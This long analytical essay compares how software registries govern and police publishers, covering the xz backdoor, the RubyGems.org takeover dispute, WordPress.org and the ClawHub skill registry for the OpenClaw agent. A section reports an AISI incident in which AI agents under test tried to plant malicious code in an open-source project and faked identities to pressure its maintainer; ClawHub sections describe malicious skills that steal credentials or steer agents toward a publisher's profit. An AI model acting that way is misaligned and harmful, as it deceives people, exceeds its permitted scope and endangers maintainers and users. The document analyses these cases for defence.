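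The automatic checks didn't stop the infected version either. It reached testing on 5 March, about a week after it entered unstable, because nobody had reported a serious bug.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by chance. While measuring the database's performance on a computer running Debian unstable, he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and told Debian on 28 March. Debian went back to an older version of xz within a day, and the backdoor never reached the stable branch.

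It was lucky that someone so persistent noticed such a small delay, but staging allowed more than 16 months for such a discovery before the next stable release. Suppose that the people who run Debian's early branches have a 3% chance each week of noticing a backdoor like this one. The usual five-day wait before a package enters testing would catch only about 2% of such attacks. The 76 weeks between the upload of xz 5.6.0 and the release of Debian 13 would catch about 90%. An attacker who got the code in just before the freeze, about four months before a release, would face only a 40% chance of discovery. The 3% is a guess, but the comparison shows why the long wait for stable protects users far better than the short one for testing.

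Arch has no stable branch, and its official collection sent the compromised versions of xz to ordinary users. These users escaped the backdoor because the attacker's script added it only when someone built xz as a package for Debian, Red Hat or a similar system.

### An AI model that pressed a maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, ran a routine test of hacking ability in July 2026 with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's incident report. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. *UK AI tests find Claude &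 GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol both took unsanctioned actions, and Lagonsin calls the attempted attack on the open-source project the most serious of them. In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had attacked the project.

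The model used much the same social tactic as the xz attacker, without anyone spending two years posing as a helpful volunteer. Suppose the xz campaign took 1,000 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour, or $50,000. If an agent could do the same work for $500, an attacker with the same budget could target 100 maintainers at once and would need only one to give in. These prices are invented, and no model has kept up such a deception for years in public view. But a long record of useful contributions was good evidence of sincerity partly because it was expensive to fake.

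Maintainers will therefore have to give less weight to a contributor's friendly history, and very little to agreement among unfamiliar accounts. Requiring two people to approve each release helps if the other maintainers have met at least one of them. Parts of Debian's membership process have the same weakness. A capable model could prepare good packages for six months and answer an application manager's questions by email. It would have more trouble meeting a developer in person, but Debian accepts a scanned passport as an alternative, and an image generator could help forge one.

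### What review costs

Because Debian is cautious, users of its stable release run old software. A new version of a program released just after the freeze will probably take more than two years to reach stable. Debian offers newer versions of some packages separately, and its security team sends urgent fixes straight to stable. Both depend on volunteers, who often have to rewrite a fix for a version that its author stopped supporting long ago.

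The NEW queue also depends on a small group, and a developer whose package has waited for months can do little to speed it up. The same shortage of people left PyPI's name requests more than a year behind, and it discourages developers from offering packages.

Many programs never get into Debian. Its main collection excludes software whose licence doesn't meet Debian's definition of free, and each package needs someone willing to maintain it. In the 26 months before Debian 13, the project added about 18 packages a day, while PyPI now receives more than 900 new projects a day. Part of that difference is deliberate, since an operating system doesn't need every small library programmers share. An agent registry that reviewed submissions at Debian's pace would turn away most of its publishers, because people and agents can write skills much faster than they can package programs.

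Users who can't find a program in a reviewed collection often get it from a source with less review. Many Arch users turn to the AUR for this reason, and some Debian users copy unreviewed installation commands from a program's website. A stricter registry can therefore contain safer programs but leave some of its users worse off if the programs they want are outside it.

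## RubyGems: a dispute over who controls a registry

Debian has written rules on who can overrule whom, but RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby programming language, relied mostly on custom and goodwill. In September 2025, the nonprofit that operates the registry and the people who maintained its code came into conflict over who was in charge.

Ruby programmers install packages, called gems, with two free programs, RubyGems and Bundler. Bundler works out which versions a project needs. Ruby Central, which operates the registry, started in 2001 as a conference organiser. It has helped to pay for the registry's hosting since the registry opened, while volunteers did most of the other work. In 2021 Ruby Central merged with Ruby Together, a nonprofit that Bundler's lead maintainer, André Arko, had founded to pay maintainers. According to *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025), the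 merger made Ruby Central the only source of pay for running the registry but did not give it control of RubyGems or Bundler.

### How the maintainers lost access

Arko resigned from a paid advisory role at Ruby Central in June 2025 over its choice of a conference speaker. He kept a second part-time job providing backup on-call support for outages. This job cost $48,000 a year, and Ruby Central wanted to cut it. In August he offered to do it without pay in exchange for the registry's access logs, which contain users' IP addresses. Ruby Central refused. Later that month he announced rv, a tool that might one day replace both RubyGems and Bundler. Samuel Giddins, Ruby Central's security engineer, was also working on rv and had just given notice.

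Ruby Central wanted both men out of the registry's live systems, but its director of open source, Marty Haught, had no power to remove them. Five maintainers, including Arko and Giddins, owned the GitHub account that held the code. That account also gave control over the registry, because one of its teams could put new code on the live servers and another could change a gem's owners, block users and reset passwords. Ruby Central therefore had to control the account to be sure of keeping someone out of the registry.

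*RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) uses access logs and interviews to reconstruct two rounds of removals. Richard Schneeman, who wrote it, joined Ruby Central's open-source committee after the events. On 10 September, the maintainer Hiroshi Shibata made Haught an owner and removed Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde. Haught had asked for the change but had not made the timing clear. Shibata restored the three men six days later, and Haught remained an owner. In the meantime, Emde had proposed a charter under which maintainers would vote on removing someone's access.

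On 18 September, Ruby Central's board decided that Arko and Giddins should lose their access to the live service and their right to change the code. Haught removed them from the account. He also removed Emde and Bundler's most active contributor, David Rodríguez, although neither was leaving Ruby Central. He had meant only to reduce all four people's permissions, but he couldn't undo the removals unless each person accepted a new invitation. Within an hour he apologised and wrote that the board had forced him to act because of legal risk.

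Six long-standing maintainers left the project or were removed from it. One of them, Ellen Dash, published an account the next day, and Tsai (2025) quotes her description of a "hostile takeover". According to schneems, all six quit in protest, whereas Arko maintains that Ruby Central removed the whole team. The logs partly support both accounts, since Josef Šimánek removed himself but Ruby Central removed Dash, without telling her why.

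### Security and money

Ruby Central's *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025) cited the nonprofit's legal duties and a rise in attacks on software registries, and promised that it would hold the access only "temporarily". Brockmeier objects that the latest attack on RubyGems.org came from strangers publishing malicious gems, which removing maintainers does not prevent. A month later, Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* (2025) gave the more specific explanation that people had left and their contracts no longer governed what they did with their access.

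The removals also did not cover the most powerful credentials. On 30 September, Arko told Haught that he could still get into the registry's production systems because nobody had changed the operators' shared passwords. His access included the root account, which has full control of the registry's Amazon cloud services. Ruby Central treated this as a security incident in *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event*. It found no evidence of harm, but Arko, who denies hacking, says it threatened to sue him for it.

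Others blamed money. The software developer Joel Drapper reports in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover* that Shopify, a large sponsor, demanded that Ruby Central take full control of the code. Ruby Central denies that any sponsor set conditions or a deadline, but one of its directors, Freedom Dumlao, had written that the board had to put controls in place by a deadline or lose the funding that kept the service online.

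The incident report includes a message from 26 August in which Haught already planned to speed up Arko's removal. Drapper's anonymous source says a funder made the demand at a conference more than a week later. So the wish to remove Arko probably predated the funder's demand, though money may still have determined when the board acted.

### The server, the code and the right to decide

Both sides talked about "RubyGems" as one thing, but they were fighting over three kinds of control.

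| Control over | Before September 2025 | Written rules at the time | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server and its data | Volunteers and contractors ran it, and Ruby Central paid | A privacy policy, but no legal agreements with all the operators and no procedure for removing one | Ruby Central |
| The source code of RubyGems and Bundler | The maintainers | Short policies on adding and removing maintainers | The Ruby core team, with Ruby Central sharing the management |
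| The right to decide policy | The board decided on money, and the maintainers on code | Nothing on who prevailed if they disagreed | Ruby Central's board for the registry; the core team and Ruby Central for the code |

Ruby Central had no procedure for removing an operator, so it didn't know how much access it needed to revoke. It revoked too much of Rodríguez's access and too little of Arko's.

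Arko (2026) points out in *Four months of Ruby Central moving Ruby backward* that the code had a rule requiring existing maintainers to approve any removal. But Ruby Central could cite the projects' own introductory pages, which described it as their manager. No document named anyone who could decide between the two claims.

That gap made waiting risky. Any owner of the account could remove all the others within minutes, so each side had a reason to remove the other first. Members of Ruby Central's committee expected retaliation. On 14 September, Arko said that he would get someone to restore his permissions whether or not Ruby Central approved. When Emde and the others got their access back, Ruby Central asked them, as Emde recalls, not to take revenge, and the truce lasted two days.

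Arko quotes Haught as writing on 18 September that Ruby Central had made "the mistake of conflating ownership of the code with ownership of the infra", which was the underlying problem. Even before the board met, the committee's preferred solution was to move the RubyGems and Bundler code to the Ruby language's own GitHub account.

On 17 October, Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the core team he leads would take over RubyGems and Bundler (LWN, 2025). Ruby Central kept ownership of RubyGems.org, but by then it had lost most of the people who knew how to run the service. Nobody had consulted the former maintainers about the transfer. All six nevertheless offered to give Matsumoto their own rights, including the trademark applications for Bundler's name, once they reached a legal settlement with Ruby Central (Arko, 2025, *We want to move Ruby forward*).

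They still had no settlement nine months later. Arko (2026) writes in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* that Ruby Central would withdraw its threat to sue only if he dropped his claims to Bundler's name and to back pay, and that it had left his latest offer unanswered for 30 days. Five of the seven directors from the time of the takeover had left the board. The registry kept running, and in September 2026 Jenny Shen, a Shopify employee and one of the registry's maintainers, gave a conference talk on features she had helped add over the past year.

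### Why an operator wants clear control

Ruby Central may be responsible under European privacy law if someone misuses the registry's logs, and a volunteer who has left owes it nothing once their contract has ended. It therefore needs to know who can access its systems and be able to stop them. In February 2025, Arko had removed the person who held ownership of the GitHub account on Ruby Central's behalf. Haught therefore had to ask the maintainers for any change, and they included the two people he wanted to remove.

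According to the logs, unused access had also built up. During the clean-up on 18 September, 15 developers lost their places on teams that controlled the code, the registry's deployment or its admin panel. Fourteen of them had contributed nothing since 2022, including two who had never contributed. An attacker who stole one of their accounts could have done a lot of damage, and the Shai-Hulud worm was spreading through stolen npm accounts that same week.

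This is a good argument for controlling the server. It also partly applies to the code, because nearly every Ruby programmer runs RubyGems or Bundler and a malicious release would reach them all. Someone has to be responsible for those releases, but it need not be the organisation that runs the server, and the core team now shares that responsibility. Liability also does not explain why Dash received no reason for her removal. In March 2026, the board of Ruby Central accepted that it had not involved the maintainers or the wider community as it should have.

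### How users can check an operator

Few outsiders could have noticed this as it happened. GitHub shows people's roles only to those with the right to change the code, and only the owners of the top-level account could read the log of who had removed whom. Ruby Central's board has never published its minutes, so outsiders cannot check whether it discussed a sponsor's deadline. An independent security audit was inconclusive because key logs no longer existed.

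Schneeman's report gave users a fairly candid account. He checked what people told him against a second source and listed Ruby Central's mistakes. But the report appeared six months after the events, and he was examining the conduct of a committee of which he was by then the only member. By comparison, a farmer in Valencia could challenge a ditch-rider within a week, before a court on which the syndic of that canal had no vote.

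A public log of every change in administrators would take very little work to keep. It would record who gained or lost access, who made the change and why, and someone other than the operator would keep a copy. Schneeman recommends giving the reasons for a change to the person affected and their colleagues. Publishing those reasons would also have shown users on 10 September that control of the registry was changing, though an operator might need to withhold details during a break-in.

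### Leaving when the names stay behind

Anyone may copy open-source code and develop it separately, which is called forking. In theory this limits an operator's power, because people who dislike its decisions can leave with the code. In this dispute, neither side wanted to be the one to fork. On the call of 17 September, the maintainers suggested that Ruby Central fork the parts it needed. Ruby Central later explained that a fork could not have become the official, secure source of the tools while other people could publish gems under the original names.

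RubyGems.org controls who may publish under the names "bundler" and "rubygems-update". After the second round of removals, Ruby Central withdrew the maintainers' access to those names too. Bundler queries the registry for available gems and versions each time it works out what to install, and Tagwerker (2026), in *Rails World '26*, puts this traffic at tens of millions of requests a day. The projects making these requests would all have kept fetching Ruby Central's version of Bundler, however good a fork was.

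In October 2025 the former maintainers launched a rival server, gem.coop. It copies every gem from RubyGems.org as it appears, so a user can switch by changing one line in a project's settings. An optional version, still in testing, hides new releases for 48 hours. Publishers can also get their own namespace, which prevents a stranger from publishing a gem that seems to come from a well-known company.

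Because gem.coop copies RubyGems.org, users can switch servers easily, but they are still subject to Ruby Central's decisions. If Ruby Central gives a name to a new owner, gem.coop will presumably pass on the new owner's releases. Publishers have a harder choice. Suppose a gem has 10,000 users and 2% of them have switched to gem.coop. A publisher who leaves RubyGems.org and publishes only in her own namespace on gem.coop keeps at most 200 users until the rest change their settings. If she publishes in both places, she keeps all her users, but Ruby Central loses nothing.

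So the threat of leaving is weak while a rival is small, and the rival stays small for the same reason. The maintainers' departure hurt Ruby Central much more, but did not force it to give up RubyGems.org. By Arko's count, Ruby Central lost nine of its ten open-source contributors, including six of the seven people who operated the registry.

### A takeover under a written rule

The case of WordPress.org, the plugin registry for the WordPress website software, shows that a written rule may not protect publishers either. In October 2024, Matt Mullenweg, who controls the registry, took over the listing of Advanced Custom Fields, a plugin with more than two million installations. The plugin belonged to WP Engine, a hosting company that competes with his company, Automattic, and had just sued him. He replaced it with a modified copy under a new name, citing a security problem. The listing kept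 its address, reviews and users, so websites that updated automatically received his version.

The registry's guidelines let its staff change a plugin without the developer's consent in the interest of public safety. But the guidelines left the operator to judge what public safety required, even when the developer was suing him.

In December 2024, a federal judge in California ordered the defendants to return the listing and restore WP Engine's access to the registry while the case continued, and they complied within days. In September 2025, she dismissed some of WP Engine's claims, including its antitrust claims as first written, and let others proceed. Both rulings came before trial, so neither settled when an operator may take over a listing. A smaller publisher might not have been able to afford the lawsuit.

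### Charters, elected seats and trustees

Emde based his proposed charter on the one used by Homebrew, a package manager whose rules let only active contributors decide its direction. The charter would have given Ruby Central a procedure for asking the maintainers to remove Arko. But only people who already had access could have voted, and Ruby Central would have remained liable for a server without being able to revoke anyone's access unless those voters agreed. A charter for a registry has to cover the server and the code separately.

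Governance rules also have to bind whoever holds the passwords. Arko notes that Ruby Central's new draft rules require maintainers to approve removals, the same rule he accuses Ruby Central of breaking. The founders of gem.coop asked Mike McQuaid, who helped write Homebrew's charter, to help with theirs, although he had publicly criticised Arko's leadership. In *Bootstrapping gem.coop Governance*, McQuaid argues that the new server needs formal, democratic rules and open finances.

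Ruby Central's directors choose their own successors, whereas the Python Software Foundation, which owns PyPI, holds elections for its board. Even two elected directors out of seven could have made a difference, even if they lost every vote, because they would have known what the board was deciding and could have asked why nobody had consulted the maintainers. Deciding who can vote is difficult, though. Debian admits its voters one at a time, but if every account on an open registry had a vote, anyone could create a thousand accounts before an election.

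An outside trustee could hold the registry's domain name and a spare set of top-level credentials, with written instructions on when to hand them over. The operator could still remove a departing employee the same day, but it couldn't take over the whole project without the trustee's agreement. Matsumoto nearly filled this role for the code, since both sides were willing to give it to him. But he stepped in only after the maintainers had left, and one party to the dispute kept RubyGems.org itself.

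## ClawHub: an open skill registry and its enforcement rules

ClawHub's operators wrote most of its rules after attackers had started using the registry. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. The programmer Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in Austria. According to Fortune (2026), the agent runs continuously on the user's own machine and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can manage email and control a web browser, so a malicious skill can reach a user's messages, saved passwords and cryptocurrency.

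The registry held 2,857 skills at the start of February 2026. By 31 May it had 67,478, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). It grew by about 540 skills a day, or 30 times the rate at which Debian added packages before its last release. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that new listings had fallen from their spring peak by the end of their study.

### A week-old account and four reports

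OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), a page dated 2 February, sets out the registry's first rules. Anyone could publish a skill from a GitHub account that was at least a week old. Any signed-in user could report a skill, with a reason, and could have up to 20 active reports at a time. ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. Moderators could then restore the skill, delete it or ban the publisher. OpenClaw recruited volunteer moderators through its chat server.

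These numbers suited a registry where each offender published one or two skills, but one publisher soon had 354 malicious skills. Hiding them all through reports alone would have taken 1,416 reports, or the full reporting allowance of 71 users.

The same rule made it easy to attack honest publishers. Four accounts working together could hide 20 skills before reaching their report limits. If a report stopped counting as active once ClawHub hid the skill, the four could hide any number of skills. Under the rules, people who abused reporting risked a ban, but a ban is a weak deterrent to someone who can easily open another account.

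### The campaigns of early 2026

The first known malicious skills appeared on 27 January 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes how they worked. Most posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and came with 500 to 700 lines of convincing documentation. The documentation warned that the skill needed another program, which the user had to download or install by pasting a command into a terminal. That program stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

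The attackers made little effort to hide. In many of the skills, the harmful command was in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, and OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first one within minutes. A publisher called hightower6eu repeatedly uploaded the same few skills with random endings on their names, including 28 copies of an "auto-updater". Its skills had almost 7,000 downloads in total.

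The security company Koi (2026) audited the whole registry and named the main attack campaign ClawHavoc. Koi also found a few attacks that were harder to spot. Two skills searched a betting market as advertised, but a line buried in their working code gave the attacker control of the computer. A supposed weather tool sent the agent's settings file, which contained its secret keys, to an outside address.

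By about 3 February, hightower6eu's account was gone from ClawHub, but copies of the skills remained on GitHub, where OpenClaw archives every version of every skill. Anyone who installed them from the archive could still get the malware.

ClawHub then began to scan skills and block downloads of those it judged malicious, but the attackers came back. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two of them used nearly the same fake requirement as the January skills, with a new server behind it. Another security company had exposed a third, omnicogg, in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

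The other two skills contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice and told the agent to always use links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its publisher could buy a new token before them and sell it at a profit. When Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

### Why the published counts differ

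Published counts of malicious skills from the first three weeks range from 14 to 1,184. The lowest comes from Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*, which relied on an early version of OpenSourceMalware's report. A few days later, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) put the count at more than 200. The highest comes from the Chinese security company Antiy, as reported in VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* (2026). An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, found far fewer than Koi did in a registry of about the same size.

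| Malicious skills | Source | Period or cut-off date | What the researchers examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Tom's Hardware | 27–29 January | A search for suspicious skills | No total given |
| Over 230 | ThaiCERT | 27 January – 1 February | ClawHub and GitHub together | No total given |
| 341 | Koi | About 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 12% |
| 386 | OpenSourceMalware | 2 February | Skills from seven publishers | No total given |
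| 1,184 | VPN Central | 5 February | Packages from 12 accounts | Disputed |
| 824 | Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | Under 8% |
| 49 | *ClawdPwned* | Not stated | 2,556 skills | 2% |

The early counts differ mostly because they were made at different times. OpenSourceMalware raised its count for 27 to 29 January from 14 to 28, and the big uploads began on 31 January. The counts also overlap heavily, because hightower6eu published most of the skills that OpenSourceMalware found and many of those on Koi's list. Adding the counts together would include the same skills several times.

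Koi's two figures are the easiest to compare because the company examined the whole registry both times. The number of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but the registry nearly quadrupled, so the malicious share fell by about a third.

Antiy's count of 1,184 is hard to reconcile with Koi's 824, which came 11 days later. Antiy attributed 677 packages to a single account, whereas the largest publisher in OpenSourceMalware's count had 354. Antiy may have counted each version of a skill separately, or included some that were no longer listed. *SkillGate* (2026) repeats Antiy's figure and puts it at roughly 20% of all listed skills. That would be right if ClawHub had about 5,900 skills at the time, but 1,184 would be 41% of the registry when Koi first audited it and 11% when Koi examined it on 16 February.

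The low figure in *ClawdPwned* would make sense if its snapshot lacked hightower6eu's skills, either because the researchers took it before 31 January or because the account was already gone. One publisher's skills can make a young registry look several times more dangerous.

### Penalties from mildest to harshest

ClawHub's rules are now much more detailed. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* no longer mentions a number of reports that hides a skill automatically. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* lists what publishers may not do, including flooding the search results with near-identical skills, inflating download counts, and opening new accounts to get around a ban. OpenClaw does not rank its penalties, but they run roughly in this order:

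| Step | When ClawHub uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A signed-in user thinks a listing is unsafe or misleading | Staff can review the listing |
| Warning | Daily checks find strong signs that a publisher is abusing the registry | The publisher has until a deadline to fix the problem |
| Blocked version | A scanner judges one version malicious | The owner can read the results and upload a corrected version |
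| Hold | A severe finding or policy problem needs review | ClawHub may hide the listing, or hide the publisher's future uploads |
| Removal | A listing breaks the rules | ClawHub deletes the listing, in some cases permanently |
| Restricted publishing | An account breaks the rules | The publisher can't upload |
| Ban | The offence is severe or repeated | The publisher loses the account, and ClawHub hides its skills |

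The warning is the step closest to the small first fines in Castellón. ClawHub checks publishers' behaviour every day and can automatically send a warning if signs of abuse reach the level at which it would consider a ban. If the publisher is still at that level in the next check after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without another human decision. Weaker signs can't trigger this automatic penalty. OpenClaw added the daily checks and warnings after May 2026.

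This procedure suits someone who has published 300 thin, machine-written skills and might stop when told to. A thief would use the time before the deadline to reach more victims. OpenClaw therefore does not promise a warning for "obvious abuse", and a severe finding can lead straight to a hold. The publishers Unit 42 reported in May were banned outright.

ClawHub's rules also lack a step between the warning and the loss of the account. A publisher who misses the deadline can lose the account at once, although a temporary limit would stop the flood of uploads just as well. Johnson's rules for AI contributors include such a step. It would help on ClawHub because an agent may be doing the publishing and nobody may read the warning email.

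### When one false alarm hides everything

A registry can withdraw one version of a skill, remove the whole listing, or ban the account behind it. Some skill registries combine these actions, so any ban also hides everything the publisher has uploaded. A single false alarm or stolen token can then cut users off from sound skills.

ClawHub has since partly separated these actions. It can block a version or hide a listing without acting against the account. But banning a user still revokes their access tokens, hides the skills they own and removes their comments, according to the copy of ClawHub's moderator guide on Tessl, another skill registry. A hold on an account can also hide all of its skills.

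Holds and bans can both be undone. When an administrator lifts a mistaken hold, ClawHub restores the skills it had hidden, except those with a separate problem, according to a guide from OpenClaw. Unbanning works similarly, but the publisher has to create new tokens. In May 2026, the contributor vyctorbrzezowski (2026) pointed out in *fix* that ClawHub restores skills in stages, and proposed a check that would stop the process if someone banned the publisher again before it finished.

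Even a temporary mistake does more damage when it covers a whole account. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 1% of honest skills and a publisher has 50. If ClawHub hides only the flagged skills, the publisher loses half a skill on average. If a single alarm hides the whole account, the publisher has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of losing all 50 and loses about 20 on average. This risk rises with the number of skills, so it is greatest for the publishers who contribute most.

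Hiding the whole account at once was the right response to hightower6eu, because reviewing its 354 listings one by one would have left most of them available for longer. By waiting for several alarms, an operator could keep much of that speed and still give honest publishers much of the protection of individual review. If it took three flagged skills to hide an account, an honest publisher's risk of being hidden by false alarms would fall to about 1.4%, while someone uploading hundreds of copies of the same malware would reach the limit almost immediately. The real risk would be somewhat higher, because one person's skills tend to resemble one another and can set off the same false alarm. PyPI's quarantine has the opposite fault to ClawHub's early reporting rule, because it applies to a single project and not to the owner's others.

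### How a publisher can object

A publisher who disagrees with a scanner can ask ClawHub to scan the skill again. According to OpenClaw, the owner of a hidden listing may also be able to appeal from its page. The appeal should explain what has changed or why the finding is wrong. People who can't sign in because of a ban have a separate form. ClawHub's staff decide all of these cases, and the rules set no deadline for an answer.

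A case from March 2026 shows why appeals can be hard to judge. A publisher called iret77 objected that ClawHub had marked a skill as suspicious because earlier versions contained installation scripts. The latest version contained no code, but its instructions told users to download the script from GitHub and run it immediately. The publisher may well have been honest, but moving the script to GitHub left ClawHub with less to inspect and meant the script could change after a scan. ClawHub's current rules forbid such commands unless users can clearly review what they will run.

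### Plugins under official names

ClawHub also lists plugins, which add code to OpenClaw itself. A plugin's name can begin with its publisher's namespace, as in "@openclaw/security-gate", and users naturally take that as a sign of who made it. In June 2026, researchers at Manifold Security found 23 plugins under "@openclaw" or "@clawhub" that belonged to unrelated accounts. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reports that 557 of the registry's 1,508 plugins had such a prefix.

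All 23 could run code, and some could make payments or export an agent's settings. The researchers read them and found nothing malicious, but an attacker could have used the same opening.

ClawHub already had a rule against this. In May, OpenClaw's documentation stated that the registry would reject a plugin whose prefix didn't match its owner, using "@openclaw" as the example. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that the rule left a gap because ClawHub had not reserved the official names for every plugin already in the registry. Its operators had changed the rule for new uploads without checking existing plugins, which would have taken a single search of 1,508 names.

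Manifold reported the problem on 17 June. By 19 June, ClawHub had delisted all 23 plugins and added a procedure for naming disputes, according to HEAL Security (2026).

OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* describes that procedure. A claimant opens a public issue and gives evidence, such as control of a matching GitHub organisation, an internet domain or an npm name. Staff can then transfer or rename the listing, hide it, redirect the old name, or refuse. They weigh the evidence against how many people use the listing and how risky a change would be.

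PyPI's administrators apply much stricter tests than ClawHub's staff do before they reassign a name. ClawHub's staff can therefore deal with an impostor in days, but a publisher can't predict what they will decide. Under ClawHub's rules, Kik would have had a fair chance of getting the name "kik" from Azer Koçulu, as it did at npm.

### What became of 627 malicious skills

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on enforcement in *From Instructions to Exploits*. They collected 66,157 ClawHub skills on 20 April 2026 and ran them through a scanner they had built, which flagged 2,473. They ran the flagged skills in an isolated environment, reviewed the results by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.9% of those collected.

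Two publishers, hightower6eu with 354 skills and sakaen736jih with 198, accounted for 88% of the 627. When Zhao and colleagues checked ClawHub again on 15 July, every skill from both was gone. Only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable. ClawHub had labelled 19 of these malicious and the other four suspicious.

The 96% figure probably overstates how many of the malicious skills ClawHub removed in under three months. In early February, OpenSourceMalware had counted exactly 354 skills by hightower6eu and noted that the account had already gone from ClawHub. The April collection therefore probably included old copies, perhaps from the GitHub archive. If so, more than half of the 627 had disappeared from the registry before the study began, and their absence in July doesn't show what ClawHub did in between.

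The share of malicious skills removed is also lower without the two big publishers. The other publishers had 75 malicious skills between them, including all 23 that were still on ClawHub in July, though with a warning label. That is 31% of the smaller publishers' malicious skills. This fits the rest of the evidence that ClawHub can remove a prolific offender in one step but has more trouble with people who publish one or two harmful skills.

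One of the smaller publishers, zaycv, had eight skills in OpenSourceMalware's February count and 20 in April. Unless OpenSourceMalware missed a dozen in February, the account kept publishing malware after a public report had named it.

Zhao and colleagues did not establish when each skill disappeared or who removed it. Some publishers may have deleted their own skills, and a banned publisher could have uploaded the same malware under a new name. The follow-up also didn't cover skills that appeared after 20 April, such as the two from May that Unit 42 found. The follow-up shows that known malicious skills rarely stay on ClawHub for long without at least a label. Users need to know how many people install a new malicious skill before ClawHub reacts, and nobody has published that figure.

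The fall in the malicious share, from 12% in Koi's first audit to 0.9% in April, is also weaker evidence than it seems. The later study found more malicious skills, but their share fell because the registry had grown to 23 times its earlier size, mostly with harmless listings.

### Who writes the rules

Since mid-2026, OpenClaw has belonged to the OpenClaw Foundation, an American nonprofit with a small paid staff. In its announcement, OpenClaw promises to keep the software open and independent, but adds that "Peter [Steinberger] keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Steinberger now works for OpenAI, where he leads a team working on shared product improvements. OpenAI is also a major donor to the foundation and has committed to supporting its independence.

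The foundation describes its role as providing good governance and stable funding, and paying the people who do the work. Its councils deal with agent identity, agent profiles, evaluation and use in companies. None covers ClawHub's rules, and the announcement mentions no elected seats for users or publishers. The Chinese technology company Tencent supplies full-time maintainers whose work includes ClawHub, so a large partner has more influence on the registry than the thousands of people who publish there.

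ClawHub's code is public, so anyone, including publishers, can propose a change to how bans work, as vyctorbrzezowski did. But someone on the project has to accept the change, and a publisher who loses an appeal cannot appeal to anyone outside ClawHub. Debian's developers, by contrast, can overrule their officials with a vote.

The arrangement shares a weakness with RubyGems before its dispute. The announcement puts Steinberger in charge of decisions and the foundation in charge of governance, but leaves unclear who would prevail if they disagreed about ClawHub. That could matter a great deal if, for example, a donor's plugin broke the rules.

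Outsiders also have few ways to check how the operators use their powers. ClawHub's software logs bans and lifted holds, but the public rules don't commit anyone to publishing the log, or even how many appeals succeed. Under OpenClaw's *Security*, the operators normally keep faults in ClawHub's own service private unless users have been harmed or need to act. If a fault in the moderation system hid legitimate skills for a week, the public might therefore hear of it only from publishers who noticed that their skills were missing.

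## What user feedback and automated scanners catch on skill registries

ClawHub can penalise a publisher only after someone has noticed a bad skill. On a Valencian canal, the farmer waiting for his turn watches for violations, while a skill registry relies on user feedback and automated scanners. In 2026, several research teams measured how well these work on ClawHub and on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel.

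### How ClawHub and skills.sh check a skill

ClawHub checks every new version of a skill in several ways. VirusTotal, an outside service, compares the files with the records of about 70 antivirus engines, which works best for malware that has already been identified. ClawHub also uses its own fixed rules to search the text and code for patterns such as a command that reads stored passwords. SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA, combines fixed rules with a language model that checks whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose.

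The results go to ClawScan, ClawHub's audit system, where another language model weighs them together with the skill's origin and moderation history. The model asks whether the skill is open about the powers it needs and whether its purpose justifies them. A skill can therefore run commands or use passwords and still pass. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the labels that users see:

| Label | Meaning |
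|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found nothing above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings before installing; the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | The audit found a serious concern |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The audit has not finished |
| Error | The audit could not finish |

A separate risk level (low, medium or high) describes how much power the skill has when someone uses it as intended. By September 2026, ClawHub had also added A.I.G., a Tencent scanner that uses a language model, according to a later version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*.

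Most of the studies below use ClawHub's older verdicts of "clean", "suspicious" and "malicious". The "suspicious" verdict is broad. In March, for example, ClawHub (2026) gave it to a security-audit skill that looked coherent but didn't explain how it would reach a database it mentioned.

Three security companies (Gen, Socket and Snyk) check the skills on skills.sh. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the registry publishes their results and hides skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search. Anyone who opens such a listing directly sees a warning before installing. A "Pass" can come with caveats here too. In October, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) passed a skill while noting that it runs commands and reads untrusted data that could influence the agent.

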